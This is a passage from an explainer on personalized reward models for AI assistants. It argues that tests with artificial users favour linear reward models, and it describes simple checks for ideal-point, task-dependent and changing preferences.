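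*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* beat PReF on artificial users in 2026. Its encoder produces weights for a linear reward, so the result does not show whether the reward should be linear.

### Most of the tests favour the linear model

The artificial users in these comparisons mostly have the kind of preferences that a linear model assumes:

| Test | How the users choose | Does this favour a linear model? |
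|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model against other networks, GPT-4o and Gemini | By a weighted sum of 13 features, without mistakes | Yes, the preferences are exactly linear |
| Reward-feature model against VPL | Each rater uses one of four quality scores | Yes, each rater has a single non-zero weight |
| PReF against VPL and PAL | GPT-4o plays a user who prefers two traits, such as verbose and formal | Largely, since a few directions describe the traits, but GPT-4o need not add them up linearly |

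None of these users was designed to have a favourite middle level, a taste that depends on another criterion, different weights for different tasks, or changing tastes. The tests therefore show that a linear model can learn efficiently when its assumptions hold or nearly hold, but they can't show how much accuracy it loses when people are more like Eva or Farid.

Massimino and Davenport, and also Xu and Davenport, cite studies in which ideal-point models described people's preferences better than competing models did, although those studies predate language-model assistants. A person may well have an ideal reply length, but it is less obvious that anyone has an ideal level of accuracy beyond which more is worse.

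A developer with labelled choices from real people can check whether a linear model misses some of their preferences without adopting a new model. The simplest method is to fit the linear model, add squares or products of a few named features, and see whether held-out accuracy improves. To see whether a user's tastes depend on the task, the developer can fit the user's weights on one kind of prompt and test them on another. To see whether tastes change over time, she can compare weights fitted to early and late answers to similar prompts, if each period has enough answers to distinguish change from noise.

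Such a check would also help interpret the null result of Eldagla and colleagues on Community Alignment, because their features could include the square of a criterion only if the frozen embedding already encoded it. Suppose half the annotators wanted a middling level of formality, half wanted either extreme, and the replies were spread evenly around the middle. Every annotator's best weight on formality would then be about zero, so a linear model without the squared term would find no personal taste, even though the two groups disagreed.
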